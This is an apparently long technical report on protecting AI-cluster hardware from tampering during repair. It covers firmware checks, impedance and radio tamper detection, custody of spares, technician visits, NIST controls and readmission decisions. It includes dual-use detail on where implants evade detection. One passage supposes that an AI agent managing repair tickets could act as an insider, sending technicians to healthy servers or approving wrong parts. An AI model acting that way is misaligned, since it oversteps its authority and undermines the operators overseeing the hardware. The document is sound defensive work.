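If staff cannot write the chips from outside, they should update the BMC before the start-up firmware, because on many servers the BMC can rewrite the start-up firmware. They should also trust the result less, given what iLOBleed did. Diagnostics come near the end because a firmware update changes the code under test.

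When only a GPU tray has been away, staff don't need to read the motherboard's flash chips, because those never left the operator's custody. Staff should connect the tray to a test server instead of the server it came from, because altered firmware on one of the tray's network cards might otherwise reach a sound motherboard before anyone had checked the card.

### An order of steps for a switch

A switch needs its checks in a slightly different order, because an inspector can easily check the operating system and miss the code that loads it. For example, a hash of the stored software would not have exposed the working counterfeit Catalyst, because the alteration was in its boot code.

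Staff should therefore begin with the boot code, reading its chip from outside while the switch is off and rewriting it if necessary. They should next erase or replace any removable storage, since HP's switches of 2011 and 2012 had malware on the same flash card as their boot software. They can then install the operating system from a copy obtained from the vendor and checked on another computer. The configuration should come from the operator's own backup, because a refurbished switch may arrive with accounts or forwarding rules from its previous owner.

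If the switch supports attestation, requesting it is useful only after this step, and the challenge should come from outside. At this stage, the switch should connect to the cluster only through an isolated management port, where staff can see whether it tries to contact anything. If the switch cannot attest, the outside reading is the best available evidence about its boot code and is worth repeating after installation.

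It also helps to install the newest approved software before the switch carries traffic. The upgrade that disabled some of the counterfeit Catalysts would have exposed them without an outage if it had been run on a test bench.

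## Finding added or changed components

Inventories and firmware checks will not detect an added circuit that reports nothing about itself. Finding one requires inspecting the board or measuring the circuit's effects. The results are hard to interpret on repaired hardware because normal repairs and tampering both leave fresh solder, substitute parts and broken seals. A difference from the baseline is a reason to question the workshop, but it does not prove tampering.

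Most differences have ordinary explanations. Securing Hardware lists outdated documentation, interchangeable chips, corrections to board errors, and price changes that lead a manufacturer to use a compatible part. It advises ruling these out first, then fraud for profit, because nearly every published picture of a hardware implant shows a device that helps a counterfeit pass as genuine. On a repaired board, the location of the change also matters. If the workshop reports that it replaced a voltage regulator beside the fifth GPU, that repair explains new solder there but not beside a network card.

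### Two kinds of physical reference

An inspector needs to compare the board with either a known-good sample, meaning a trusted board of the same model, or a record of the same unit from before it left, such as photographs, X-ray images or electrical measurements.

Comparing a returned board with an earlier record of the same board can reveal smaller alterations than comparing it with a sample board of the same model. Genuine boards of the same model differ slightly because component values vary and manufacturers change suppliers. An inspector using a sample has to allow for these differences, which can hide a small alteration. Using the board's own record removes most of them and leaves what has changed since staff made the record. It cannot reveal an alteration that was already present at that time.

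An earlier record of the same unit is useful after depot repair, where the operator gets its own unit back. In a vendor swap, the operator has never had the arriving unit, so it has to compare the unit with samples. The vendor could photograph and measure the replacement before shipping it. This would help detect tampering by a carrier, but not tampering in the vendor's own workshop. After a technician's visit, staff can compare the machine with its earlier record and the new part with a sample.

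Trusted samples can be hard to get. Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) point out in *Parasitic Circus* that a known-good board has to come from a trustworthy factory. An operator with thousands of identical trays has plenty of boards to compare, but has to assume that most of them are clean.

Staff can still make a physical record of a unit after it fails by photographing the board, X-raying it and taking electrical measurements that need no power. If the unit has stayed in custody until then, they can do this just before it leaves. The fault may distort some of the measurements, and opening the case may require the vendor's agreement, as with NVIDIA's DGX servers.

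### Photographs and X-rays

Photographs are the cheapest record. Staff can photograph both sides of a board before and after the repair, from the same angle and in the same light, and compare the images to find extra parts, unexpected wires, changed markings or an interposer under a memory module. Software can do some of the comparison. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) describes systems that pick out individual components in an image and help find surface flaws.

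A camera misses anything under a chip, heat sink or metal shield. Printed markings are weak evidence of a chip's identity because someone can remove or cover them, as Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) note in *PDNPulse*. A chip with the right marking in the right place may still have different circuitry inside.

X-rays show the inner layers of a board and the solder joints under its chips. Securing Hardware recommends X-raying the whole board and comparing the image with the vendor's layout diagrams, which large customers are more likely to get. An X-ray of the board taken before the repair could replace the diagrams. According to Zhu and colleagues, X-ray inspection is expensive and requires removing components from the board. Comparing X-rays from before and after the repair may require less detail, but heat sinks and thick copper would probably still obscure parts of a GPU board.

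Neither method reliably finds changes inside a chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) studies attackers who replace some of a chip's tiny standard circuit blocks with others that look almost the same. Carefully chosen replacements are likely to evade any optical inspection, though the study also presents a measure that improves detection. A repair workshop could not easily make such a change to a finished chip, but it could install a chip that someone had altered during manufacture.

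Each method can miss some changes, so it makes sense to combine them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical testing.

### Measuring a board's power network

The chips on a board get their power through a network of copper layers, voltage regulators and capacitors. An added chip that draws power from the board has to connect to this network, which slightly changes the network's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. Zhu and colleagues developed a method, PDNPulse, that detects such changes in five steps:

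1. With the board switched off, a tester places probes on several points of the power network. The probes cost about $20 each, but they connect to a network analyzer, an expensive laboratory instrument.
2. The analyzer measures impedance at frequencies from 300 kHz to 3 GHz, both at each point and between each pair of points. With n points this gives n(n + 1)/2 curves, so five points give 15.
3. Software computes the Fréchet distance between each curve and the matching curve from another board. If two people walked along the two curves without turning back, this would be the length of the shortest rope that could connect them all the way.
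4. The software combines these distances into a single score for the pair of boards, adjusted for the number of curves.
5. The tester scores genuine boards against each other and sets a threshold, for example the average score plus three standard deviations. A board that scores above the threshold against the genuine ones counts as an anomaly.

Zhu and colleagues tested 76 boards of seven designs. Some had deliberate alterations, some were real counterfeits, and others were legitimate boards that stood in for counterfeits.

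| Design | Boards tested | Difference to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom processor board | 4 | Circuits switched on for the test, including a microcontroller and a 1-ohm resistor for spying on power use | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Due | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Three added circuits that could leak data, erase memory or crash the board | All detected, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 original, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All detected, no false alarms |
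| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 original, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single threshold |
| MSI H310M computer motherboard | 4 and 3, from two production lines | One transistor of a different model | All detected, no false alarms |
| Intel I350-T4 network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper components | All detected, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from two other makers | Same design with other makers' components | All detected, no false alarms |

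These results are good, but the samples are small. For example, the method caught all five altered Arduino Due boards, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). One of those five had a very different impedance from the other four for no visible reason. Zhu and colleagues warn that a manufacturing flaw can look like tampering.

Using more probe points improved accuracy on the Arduino Due boards. Single points gave accuracies between 62.2% and 91.1%, while every tested combination of four points gave 100%.

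### What counts as a change after a repair

In the test most relevant to repairs, Zhu and colleagues removed the main chips from all five PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldered them back on. Compared with its own earlier measurement, each board scored between 2.7 and 11.4. The threshold for telling original boards from those with recycled chips was 100, so the soldering did not trigger an alarm.

This result also supports keeping a record of each unit. A board compared with itself scored at most 11.4, even after rework, so an operator with such a record might use a threshold far below 100 and detect much smaller alterations. Five boards are too few to set that threshold, and the same numbers may not apply to a larger board.

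Legitimate replacement parts are harder to deal with because a workshop that installed a genuine chip from an older batch could trigger an alarm. Of the three original PYNQ-Z2 boards, two had main chips made in the 33rd week of 2020, and one had a chip from the 21st week. The board with the older chip differed more from each of the other two than one of those two did from a board with a recycled chip.

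Both groups of motherboards were new and legitimate, and differed only in the transistor. When Zhu and colleagues swapped this part among four of the boards, the measurements changed with it. A returned board could therefore fail the test just because the workshop used an equivalent transistor. The workshop's parts list would help explain the failure if it were detailed enough to include the transistor.

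An operator who receives vendor replacements could collect samples from several batches and check which batch the new board most resembles. Zhu and colleagues did this with the Arduino Uno boards and found that one maker's boards came from two batches that looked identical. With three probe points and four sample boards from each of the four groups, they classified every board correctly. They expect the same approach to solve the PYNQ-Z2 problem, but could hardly test this with only five boards.

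To avoid needing a physical sample, Safa and colleagues simulated a board's power network from its design files. They compared the simulation with measurements of a real 242-component board in versions with different numbers of capacitors. The version that matched the simulation always scored closest to it, and most of the others were far off. In the closest case, the correct board scored 30 and one missing a capacitor on a neighboring power network scored 33, which leaves almost no room for ordinary variation between boards. An operator would also need the vendor's design files and good estimates of how the real components behave.

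### Alterations that impedance can miss

PDNPulse checks for lasting physical changes. If a workshop removes a memory chip, changes the code on it and solders it back, the impedance may not change, so the firmware checks have to catch the altered code. The method also relies on an implant drawing power from the board's power network. An implant could instead use a battery or take power from a data line, though Zhu and colleagues knew of no reported case, and a large enough battery would be easy to see.

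Small changes are also harder to detect. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of malicious changes to sensor circuits, says impedance checks should work if there is a trusted reference, but notes that an attacker who changes very few components disturbs the impedance less.

An attacker can also hide an implant next to the capacitors that steady a chip's power supply, because their low impedance masks whatever is beside them. When Zhu and colleagues simulated this, measuring at single points was at most 52.3% accurate, little better than guessing, unless the probe was right at the implant. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant worked better, but accuracy fell when they doubled the number of capacitors. They conclude that detection is harder on large, high-performance boards, which need very low impedance.

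An implant is hardest to detect this way on boards like those that carry GPUs, because their power networks need very low impedance. A GPU that draws 500 watts at about one volt needs about 500 amperes, and a board with higher impedance can't supply that much current steadily.

Other electrical tests measure how a chip behaves while it runs. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) records a microcontroller's power use during a standard task and flags any chip whose pattern differs from that of normal chips. The method is designed to screen individual chips before assembly, so it may suit a vendor's parts store better than a finished tray.

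*ChipletQuake* (2025) puts the sensor inside a processor package made of several small chips, or chiplets, on a shared base. One chiplet varies its power use and measures the effect on the shared power supply to check for changes in its neighbors or the base. This could be useful for GPUs with several chiplets, but the manufacturer would have to build it in, and the operator would have to trust the measuring chiplet.

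### Radio waves inside the case

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested a system that continuously monitors the inside of a closed metal case. One antenna sends radio waves and another receives them after they reflect off the contents. If someone opens the lid, moves a cable or inserts a probe, the received signal changes.

The system first records a reference signal while the case is known to be intact. It compares each new reading with this reference at up to 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. If the signal strength at one frequency is a and the reference strength is b, the deviation is (a − b)² / (a² + b²), which is zero when the two are equal and close to one when they are very different. The system averages the deviations and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

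To simulate an attack, a robot lowered metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty aluminum box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. A running server is a harder test because its fans move and its parts expand as they warm up. Staat and colleagues used a Dell PowerEdge 2850, an older server with two processors and 4 GB of memory, and switched the processor load between idle and full in a cycle of about three hours. For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm.

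Before the test, they took 300 readings under varying load and excluded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold high enough to avoid any false alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

The test confirmed detection at 117 of the 170 positions where the needle could enter, and those 117 were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The system is less sensitive near the walls of the case, and Staat and colleagues expect that an attacker could reach the underside of the motherboard unnoticed. Large changes such as opening a lid affected the signal more than a needle did, but their analysis does not cover attacks that insert objects that are not entirely metal.

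In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) inserted a thinner needle 20 mm deep into a desktop computer at 250 positions. The system detected every insertion when it used a 7 GHz range of frequencies. Such a wide range may conflict with radio regulations, but when they reduced it to 20 MHz around one frequency, the system missed 77.2% of the insertions.

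The system also had a panel of 64 small reflectors whose settings a computer could change. With random settings and a 20 MHz range, the system missed 24% of insertions when a fan inside the case was off. Switching on the fan caused false alarms in 83% of readings. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of insertions. With reflector settings chosen to reduce the fan's effect, it missed 23% with the fan running and had no false alarms.

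The panel also helps against an attacker who sends a radio signal to cancel the needle's effect. To design that signal, the attacker needs to know how the needle changes the readings, which they could learn from a copy of the machine. A repair workshop has an even better source, the machine itself. If the reflector settings are secret, the attacker has to work with an average over possible settings. In the best frequency ranges, fewer than 10% of insertions then escaped detection.

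None of this can distinguish an honest repair from a dishonest one, because both involve opening the case and moving its contents. Staat and colleagues also treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity. Their system could be more useful while the equipment is being shipped back from the workshop, if it had a battery and someone trustworthy recorded a new reference after the repair. Staat and colleagues have not tested it under the shocks, humidity and wide temperature range of shipping.

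### GPU trays and switches

Nobody appears to have published a test of PDNPulse or anti-tamper radio on a GPU tray or data-center switch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses protecting AI chips from their own users and reports that existing tamper protections have not been extensively tested on such chips. It mentions anti-tamper radio as an option for servers and racks, but warns that heat, false alarms and the need for maintenance make any protective enclosure difficult.

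The items in the impedance tests most similar to servers, GPUs and switches are the computer motherboard and the network card. The motherboard has more than 30 power domains (sections with their own voltage supply), and Zhu and colleagues measured one of them from six points. Measuring 30 domains the same way would take 630 curves. A tray with eight GPUs would probably need more curves, and reaching the probe points may require removing heat sinks.

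Zhu and colleagues could still tell counterfeit network cards from genuine ones when they measured through a power pin on the motherboard, with the card in its slot, although the difference was smaller. An operator might be able to check a tray's network cards in a similar way without taking the tray apart. However, the counterfeit cards differed from the genuine ones in many components, so the test does not show that the method could find one small added component through a slot.

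Anti-tamper radio has had a long test in a real server, but a GPU tray is harder to monitor. Dense metal parts block radio waves and leave areas the antennas do not cover. GPUs also produce much more heat than the two processors in the test server. A liquid-cooled tray with few fans might be easier to monitor than an air-cooled one.

False alarms could be the bigger obstacle in a large cluster. A ten-day test of a single machine would probably miss a rate of one false alarm per server per year, but across 12,500 servers that rate would produce about 34 a day. That is more than the roughly 29 daily interruptions of all kinds that Meta's failure rate implies for a cluster of this size.

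Switches rarely need repair, so staff have time to photograph every switch in the spare pool and record its impedance curves before it enters service. A switch's main forwarding chip presumably also needs a low-impedance power supply, so measurements near it may have the same weakness as on a GPU board. Measurements may work better near the management processor and boot memory, where an implant could affect how the switch starts.

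### Whether a search is worth the cost

Securing Hardware considers most searches for implants poor value, and the work involved helps to explain why. A thorough examination of a server motherboard, with its thousand or more components, follows roughly these steps:

1. List every component and compare the list with the vendor's most detailed documentation.
2. Ask the vendor about unexpected modules and wires, and analyze any that it cannot explain.
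3. Identify extra parts by their markings and measure their signals in a running system. Then remove them, copy their firmware, open them up and compare them under magnification with known-good parts.
4. X-ray the board and examine anything that looks different from the layout diagrams.
5. Repeat the analysis for all the remaining components.

Examining about 1,100 components would take one person 275 hours, or nearly seven weeks, even at only 15 minutes each. Securing Hardware puts the price at six or perhaps seven figures and says that only a handful of companies can do the work well. Examining 3,300 repaired units a year at $100,000 each would cost $330 million.

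Inspectors also have little to look for. Securing Hardware was written after press reports of implants that gave no details an inspector could use to recognize one. Without such details, a quick look can't rule out an implant, and a thorough inspection requires taking the board apart. The paper argues that most organizations would gain more by fixing weaknesses that are easier to exploit and asking their vendors how they protect the supply chain.

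This advice is convincing for a company that wants to search all its servers because of a news story. The case is different for one GPU tray returning from two weeks in a workshop to a cluster that holds valuable model weights. The operator knows when someone could have altered the tray and what repair it was supposed to receive. If staff documented the tray before it left, they can limit the search to differences the repair does not explain. Securing Hardware itself makes an exception for critical infrastructure whose owners already have a mature, well-funded security program, which a developer with such a cluster ought to have.

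For this tray, staff could start with photographs, X-rays and impedance measurements at the same points as before. Suppose the workshop replaced a voltage regulator, and the images also show a new six-pin chip near the BMC. Staff would ask the vendor about that chip. If the vendor could not explain it, staff could pay a laboratory to examine only that chip. If time is short, staff could again use the order of priority in Securing Hardware, which starts with parts on slow serial connections, since these often link management chips and firmware memory, and continues with unmarked parts and then larger and active ones.

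This smaller search can miss an alteration inside a chip, or one hidden well from all three methods. A full examination is more likely to find these, but it destroys the tray, so the operator cannot use it routinely on hardware that will return to service. It makes more sense for a unit that already looks suspicious.

Operators could also take apart a few randomly chosen units. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an AI auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples. Brundage and colleagues consider that level as a whole not yet feasible, partly for organizational reasons, but examining one repaired unit a month would be a much smaller undertaking. If one in ten units from a vendor's stock had the same added part, and the examinations could recognize it, 12 monthly examinations would have a 72% chance of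 finding at least one. The examinations would be nearly useless against an attacker who altered a single tray, because with nine repairs a day, the chance of picking that tray from the month's repairs would be about one in 270.

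## Keeping hardware in custody during repair

If an operator keeps custody of a tray throughout a repair, it has little reason to search the whole tray for added components afterwards. Staff still have to test the repair and check any part that came from outside, but the rest of the tray keeps its baseline. To keep custody, the operator needs its own technicians, a secure repair room, a stock of tested spares and strict rules for visitors.

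### Repairs inside the secure site

The simplest arrangement is a locked repair room within the same guarded area as the data hall. The operator's technicians bring a failed server there, replace the faulty part with a tested spare and put the server back in its rack. The failed part goes to a shredder or leaves the site for good, so nobody has to work out what happened to it outside. Every incoming part goes through acceptance as if it were new.

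A trained technician with the vendor's service manual can replace a network card or a BMC module this way. Repairing a GPU board also takes soldering equipment, spare chips and diagnostic software. The Chinese workshops already repair NVIDIA GPUs, which suggests that companies other than the manufacturer can do this. At the prices the larger one charges, nine GPU repairs a day would cost $4.6 million to $9.2 million a year. An operator outside China would probably pay more for labour and would also have to pay to secure the room. Replacing whole parts makes more sense unless a cluster has enough failures to keep such a workshop busy.

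The vendor's engineers could also work in the operator's repair room, which would give the operator their expertise without the hardware leaving the site. NIST's catalogue has a control for this, MA-7, which restricts field maintenance of chosen equipment to "trusted maintenance facilities". *Maintenance (MA)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, gives the current wording. None of the page's three classes of requirements includes MA-7, so operators have to adopt it on their own initiative.

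Whoever does the repair, the operator's staff should first remove the storage drives and keep them on site. This prevents a workshop from reading the data or altering the drives' firmware. NVIDIA's media retention service lets operators keep drives that would otherwise go back to the vendor.

### Spares tested in bulk

On-site repair only works if there are enough spares. Suppose a cluster has nine GPU faults a day, and new spares take 30 days to arrive and pass acceptance. The cluster will need an average of 270 spares in those 30 days. If the faults are independent, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or about 16. A stock of 305 would last the month about 98% of the time. If the vendor supplies only whole GPU trays, a cluster of 12,500 servers would need one spare tray for every 41 servers to hold that stock.

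When failures are rarer, the margin of spares has to be proportionally larger. With two switch failures a month and a three-month wait for new switches, an average of six spares are needed during the wait, but it takes 11 to reach the same 98%. A defective batch would invalidate both calculations, because its parts tend to fail together.

Testing spares in bulk is also easier than testing them one by one. Staff can set up the test equipment once, compare 300 parts with each other and investigate odd results without delaying a repair. NIST also recommends stockpiling critical spares, though mainly to protect against interrupted supply.

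Deliveries to the spare pool also need protection from tampering. NIST's suggestions include tamper-evident packaging, varied delivery routes, quick delivery after ordering, and intermediaries who hide the buyer's identity. Buying through an intermediary may complicate warranty claims, because the vendor has no record of selling the part to the operator.

After acceptance, staff can seal each spare in a container, photograph the numbered seal and lock the container in a cage with a camera on it. When someone takes the spare out, a second employee compares the seal with the photograph. A plain numbered seal is easy to copy, but NIST also lists optical tags and physically unclonable functions, which rely on tiny random variations that are hard to reproduce.

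Nuclear inspectors have long used similar methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare their nuclear material and inspectors then verify the amounts through measurements, checks of building layouts and surveillance. The strongest of these systems have had no known major failures, although undiscovered violations would not appear in that record. An earlier system focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

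A camera on the spares cage has the same weakness, because it cannot show a part that came in through another door and was never in the inventory. Staff therefore need to reconcile the parts counts regularly. The number on the shelf should equal the number accepted minus those installed, returned or destroyed, and every part in a server should have a withdrawal record.

### NIST's maintenance controls

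Six controls in NIST's catalogue cover most of what an operator needs to do during repairs. The wording below is condensed from the May 2026 version.

| Control | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Approve and monitor all maintenance, wherever it happens. Have a designated person approve each removal from the site, erase specified information first, check affected safeguards afterwards and keep records. |
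| MA-3, maintenance tools | Approve, control and monitor the tools, and review old approvals. |
| MA-4, nonlocal maintenance | Approve and monitor remote work, require strong authentication, keep records and close the connection afterwards. |
| MA-5, maintenance personnel | Keep a list of authorized people or companies. Verify the authorization of anyone without an escort, and have qualified staff supervise everyone else. |
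| SR-10, inspection | Inspect chosen components for tampering at random, at set intervals or when there are specified signs of a problem. |
| SR-11(2), service and repair | Maintain configuration control over chosen components that are waiting for repair or for return to service. |

These controls let the organization decide who approves a removal, what to erase and which components to inspect, so an operator could meet SR-10 on paper by inspecting very few. Cloudaware's *SR-11(2) Configuration Control for Component Service and Repair (L)(M)(H)*, a third-party copy of FedRAMP's requirements, applies SR-11(2) to all components, while FedRAMP's own *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* does not specify which components it covers. For an AI cluster, covering all components is the sensible choice, because a network card waiting on a shelf is as easy to alter as a whole server.

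FedRAMP adds its own requirement that cloud providers document the custody of their supply chain, including replacement devices, to ensure the integrity of a device before it enters the authorized system.

NIST has not yet adapted this material to AI clusters in its main draft on the subject, NIST SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson. The draft leaves the site, the supply chain and personnel to separate work, so it covers almost nothing about a technician's visit, though it describes the supply chain for AI hardware as poorly secured. NIST took comments on the draft until September 25, 2026.

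NIST (2026) scheduled separate sessions on the supply chain and on facilities, including physical and personnel security, at a July workshop on AI data centers. Repairs involve personnel security because of the technician and the supply chain because of the part the technician brings. If the sessions lead to separate guidance, operators will have to combine it themselves.

### A technician's visit

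When a vendor's technician arrives to replace a network card, reception needs to establish who the person is and whether the vendor sent them. A passport is evidence only of identity. To confirm the visit, the vendor can send the technician's name, the case number and the new card's serial number in advance, and reception can call the vendor on a number already on file. The operator's monitoring should also show a fault in the server on the work order. An unexpected visit to a healthy server is a good reason to turn the technician away, even if their badge looks genuine.

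Shops have to guard against the same trick with payment terminals, because someone posing as a repairer could replace a card reader with one that copies customers' cards. Requirement 9.5.1.3 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, covers staff training against this. According to WithPCI's reproduction of version 4.0.1, businesses must train staff to verify the identity of anyone claiming to be repair or maintenance personnel before letting them touch a device. The training must also cover how to recognize and report suspicious behaviour, and procedures to ensure that no device is installed, replaced or returned without verification, including a substitute that arrives by post. According to SECURITM's copy of version 4.0, the aim is for staff to know the types of attack and the countermeasures, and to be able to get help.

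The rule is a useful model because it gives responsibility to the people who meet the visitor. But it is easier to follow in a shop, where a clerk can compare one terminal's serial number with a list. It also does little to stop a genuine technician who has taken a bribe, so a visit needs other controls besides identity checks.

NIST warns that a technician's diagnostic equipment can carry malicious code into a facility, intentionally or not. For example, the worm on Dell's infected motherboards in 2010 came from test software. NIST's enhancements to MA-3 call for inspecting tools for unauthorized modifications and checking diagnostic media for malicious code before use. A virus scan would probably have caught Dell's worm, but is much less likely to catch code written for a single target.

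It is safer for the operator to provide the laptop. Staff can install the vendor's diagnostics from a verified copy and restore the laptop to a clean state after each visit. If the vendor insists on its own laptop, the operator can keep it on site between visits. This also keeps any data the laptop has collected on site. NIST allows equipment to leave only after someone has confirmed that it contains none of the organization's information, erased it or obtained an explicit exemption.

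Staff should move the server to the repair room before the technician touches it. If the technician lacks the necessary authorization, a further part of MA-5 requires the operator to clear the machine's working memory and remove or disconnect its permanent storage. On a GPU server, this means taking out the drives and shutting the machine down so that no model weights remain in memory. FedRAMP's Class C requires only the escort, so an operator who follows it could let an escorted technician work on a server that still has its data.

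An escort has to understand the work, because a guard who has never seen the inside of a server would not notice an extra module. NIST asks for supervisors with technical competence as well as access rights. Good escorts are expensive, and nine repairs a day, each with a four-hour visit, would require 36 hours of escort time, or between four and five full shifts.

During the visit, the escort records every part that enters and leaves. If the technician brings two network cards and installs one, the unused card and the faulty one should both leave. The serial numbers also have to match, or the technician could leave with a working card and put the faulty one back. NIST's list for maintenance records includes the date and time, the work done, the names of the technician and the escort, and the parts removed or replaced. A parts count cannot reveal a small interposer that the technician never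 declared, so the operator also needs to search people and bags on entry.

After the visit, staff recheck everything the technician could have reached. That may be a single server in the repair room, but in the data hall it includes neighbouring machines with accessible ports or unlocked doors, unless camera footage clearly rules them out. Electricians and cooling engineers can also reach those machines, so another enhancement to MA-5 requires unescorted workers to have authorization even if they are only working near the equipment. None of FedRAMP's three classes includes this enhancement.

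A technician who plugs a laptop into the management network can reach many more machines than the one under repair. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a compromise of the management systems, including baseboard management controllers (BMCs), can cascade across a cluster. Staff may then have to recheck thousands of BMCs, which is feasible only with software. Connecting the laptop directly to one server that is disconnected from the network avoids the need for these checks across the cluster.

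### Remote diagnostics by the vendor

A vendor's engineer can often diagnose a fault remotely, so no escort or search is needed. But a remote engineer with access to the BMC may be able to change firmware without anyone on site seeing it. NIST's MA-4 control therefore requires operators to approve, monitor and record this work. Its optional additions include approval for every session, a separate communications path and a check that the connection has closed.

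One of these additions, MA-4(3), requires either that the vendor's computer have security comparable to that of the system it services, or that the operator disconnect the component, erase the organization's information from it, and then inspect and clean it before reconnecting it. An AI developer probably can't verify that every laptop at a vendor's support desk is as secure as its cluster, so disconnecting the server is more realistic.

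A firewall rule may not isolate the server well enough. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the very high volume of internal traffic in training clusters makes traditional network segmentation and inspection less useful. Unplugging the server from the training network is simple and easy to verify. The vendor can then connect to it through a gateway that records the session, while one of the operator's engineers watches and can cut the connection.

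Often the vendor needs only a log file, which the operator's staff can produce by running the diagnostics themselves. They should review it carefully before sending it, because logs can contain network addresses and account names, and a memory dump from a failed GPU could contain part of a model.

### Before a unit leaves

Some units will still have to leave the operator's custody, for example because the vendor wants the failed part back. The operator prepares these units to protect its secrets and to make them easier to check if they return, and the order of the steps matters.

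1. Record the unit's serial numbers, firmware, logs and physical state before changing anything. For whatever a dead unit cannot report, staff rely on the baseline.
2. Remove the drives and any other parts the operator is entitled to keep.
3. Erase what remains, including the BMC's settings and a switch's configuration.
4. Revoke every credential the unit held. These include passwords, certificates, keys for remote access and its permission to join the cluster.
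5. Have the designated person approve the removal, then seal the package, photograph it and record who collects it.

Erasure is the least reliable step. NIST classes solid-state drives and flash memory embedded on boards as hard to erase without destroying them, and a dead board may not accept an erase command. NIST describes having two qualified people erase a device together, which protects against mistakes and false claims of erasure.

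Because of this, staff should assume that a workshop can read any secret left on the board, and should revoke those secrets even if the erasure seems to have worked. Revocation is easy if every machine has its own credentials. If all 12,500 servers share a BMC password, the operator would have to change it on the other 12,499 whenever one left. Several leave each day, so staff would soon stop changing it.

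The operator should treat a failed part the same way even if it will never come back. NIST points out that proper disposal also helps keep components off the gray market, where a discarded network card could be sold and eventually return to a data center as a spare.

### Insiders, warranties and seals

Repairing everything on site gives the operator's technicians more opportunities to tamper with hardware. The usual safeguard is to have technicians work in pairs and change the pairs often. Suppose two of 20 technicians work for an attacker. If technicians worked alone, these two would handle a tenth of the 3,300 repairs a year, or 330. If pairs were chosen at random, the two would work together on one repair in 190, or about 17 a year.

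Pairing technicians does not solve the problem, because seventeen chances are still enough to install an implant. It does make choosing a particular machine harder for an attacker if the operator assigns the pairs at the last moment. Pairing also depends on the honest technician paying attention in the other repairs.

Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as potential insiders because they act autonomously. An agent that manages repair tickets could send technicians to a healthy server or approve the wrong part. The draft recommends human approval for critical actions, and opening a server that handles model weights ought to count as one.

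Vendors may object to on-site repair. Opening the case can void support, as it does under NVIDIA's DGX terms, and a vendor may be unwilling to share its board diagnostics or sell individual chips. It may also charge for failed parts that the operator keeps. An operator has the most bargaining power before it places a large order, so it can best negotiate then for access to tools, a list of approved technicians, the right to keep parts and prompt warning of any security compromise. NIST advises passing the same security terms down to subcontractors, since the technician may work for one. If the vendor refuses, the operator has to compare the value of the warranty with the cost of checking every unit that comes back.

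An attacker may defeat a seal by opening the container without breaking it, replacing it with a copy, or replacing it with a genuine seal taken from the operator's stock. The operator can make it harder to use a stolen seal by keeping count of unused seals and having different people apply and check them. A seal is also useless if nobody looks at it before opening the container.

Ordinary handling also breaks seals, and staff who often find harmless breaks may start to ignore broken seals. The safest rule is to treat any broken or doubtful seal as a loss of custody. For a spare, this causes little disruption, because staff can put it through acceptance again while other spares cover the day's repairs.

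## Deciding whether to readmit, restrict or destroy a unit

Checks rarely remove all doubt about a unit that has been out of custody, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable for the work the unit would do.

### The four decisions

After a break in custody, the operator can readmit a unit to full or limited service, keep it in quarantine, or dispose of it.

| Decision | What the unit may do | Evidence needed |
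|---|---|---|
| Full readmission | Any work, including training the most valuable models | Support for all five claims (identity, configuration, firmware, physical state and function), and an explanation for every difference from the approved repair |
| Readmission to less sensitive work | Work on public models and data, on a separate network | Support for every claim except physical state, where the evidence may be weak or missing |
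| Continued quarantine | Tests only | A specific open question, a person responsible for answering it, and a deadline |
| Disposal | Nothing | An unexplained difference, or checks that would cost more than the unit is worth. Proof of tampering is unnecessary |

Restricting a unit to less sensitive work helps only if it cannot reach the sensitive machines. It belongs in an area like the "Black Zone" defined in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which has no network path to protected information. An ordinary research cluster may not qualify, because the draft also counts AI research and software among the assets to protect. The restriction also has to apply to each part of the unit. Otherwise a technician could move a network card from a restricted server to a sensitive one a year later.

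Quarantine needs a deadline because units accumulate, and a repair team short of spares would be tempted to use them. Disposal can mean destruction or a return to the vendor. If staff suspect tampering, they should keep the unit until someone has investigated it.

The repair team should not make the decision alone, because it is under pressure to get idle GPUs working. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorize sensitive operations and leaves each organization to list them. For operations on model weights, one of the two must hold the draft's highest clearance. An operator could add full readmission to its list and require approval from someone in security and someone responsible for the weights. Any technician should be able to quarantine a unit without approval, because a mistaken quarantine only causes a delay.

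### Three policies

An operator that receives several returned units a day needs a standing policy. The most permissive policy readmits a unit when its identity, parts list and attestation match the approved repair. Its supporters can point out that software applies these checks identically to every unit and can repeat them daily. The checks catch outdated firmware and wrong parts, which most operators are far more likely to encounter than an implant. Opening every tray for inspection also risks damaging it, and the money for inspections might prevent more attacks if spent on the management network.

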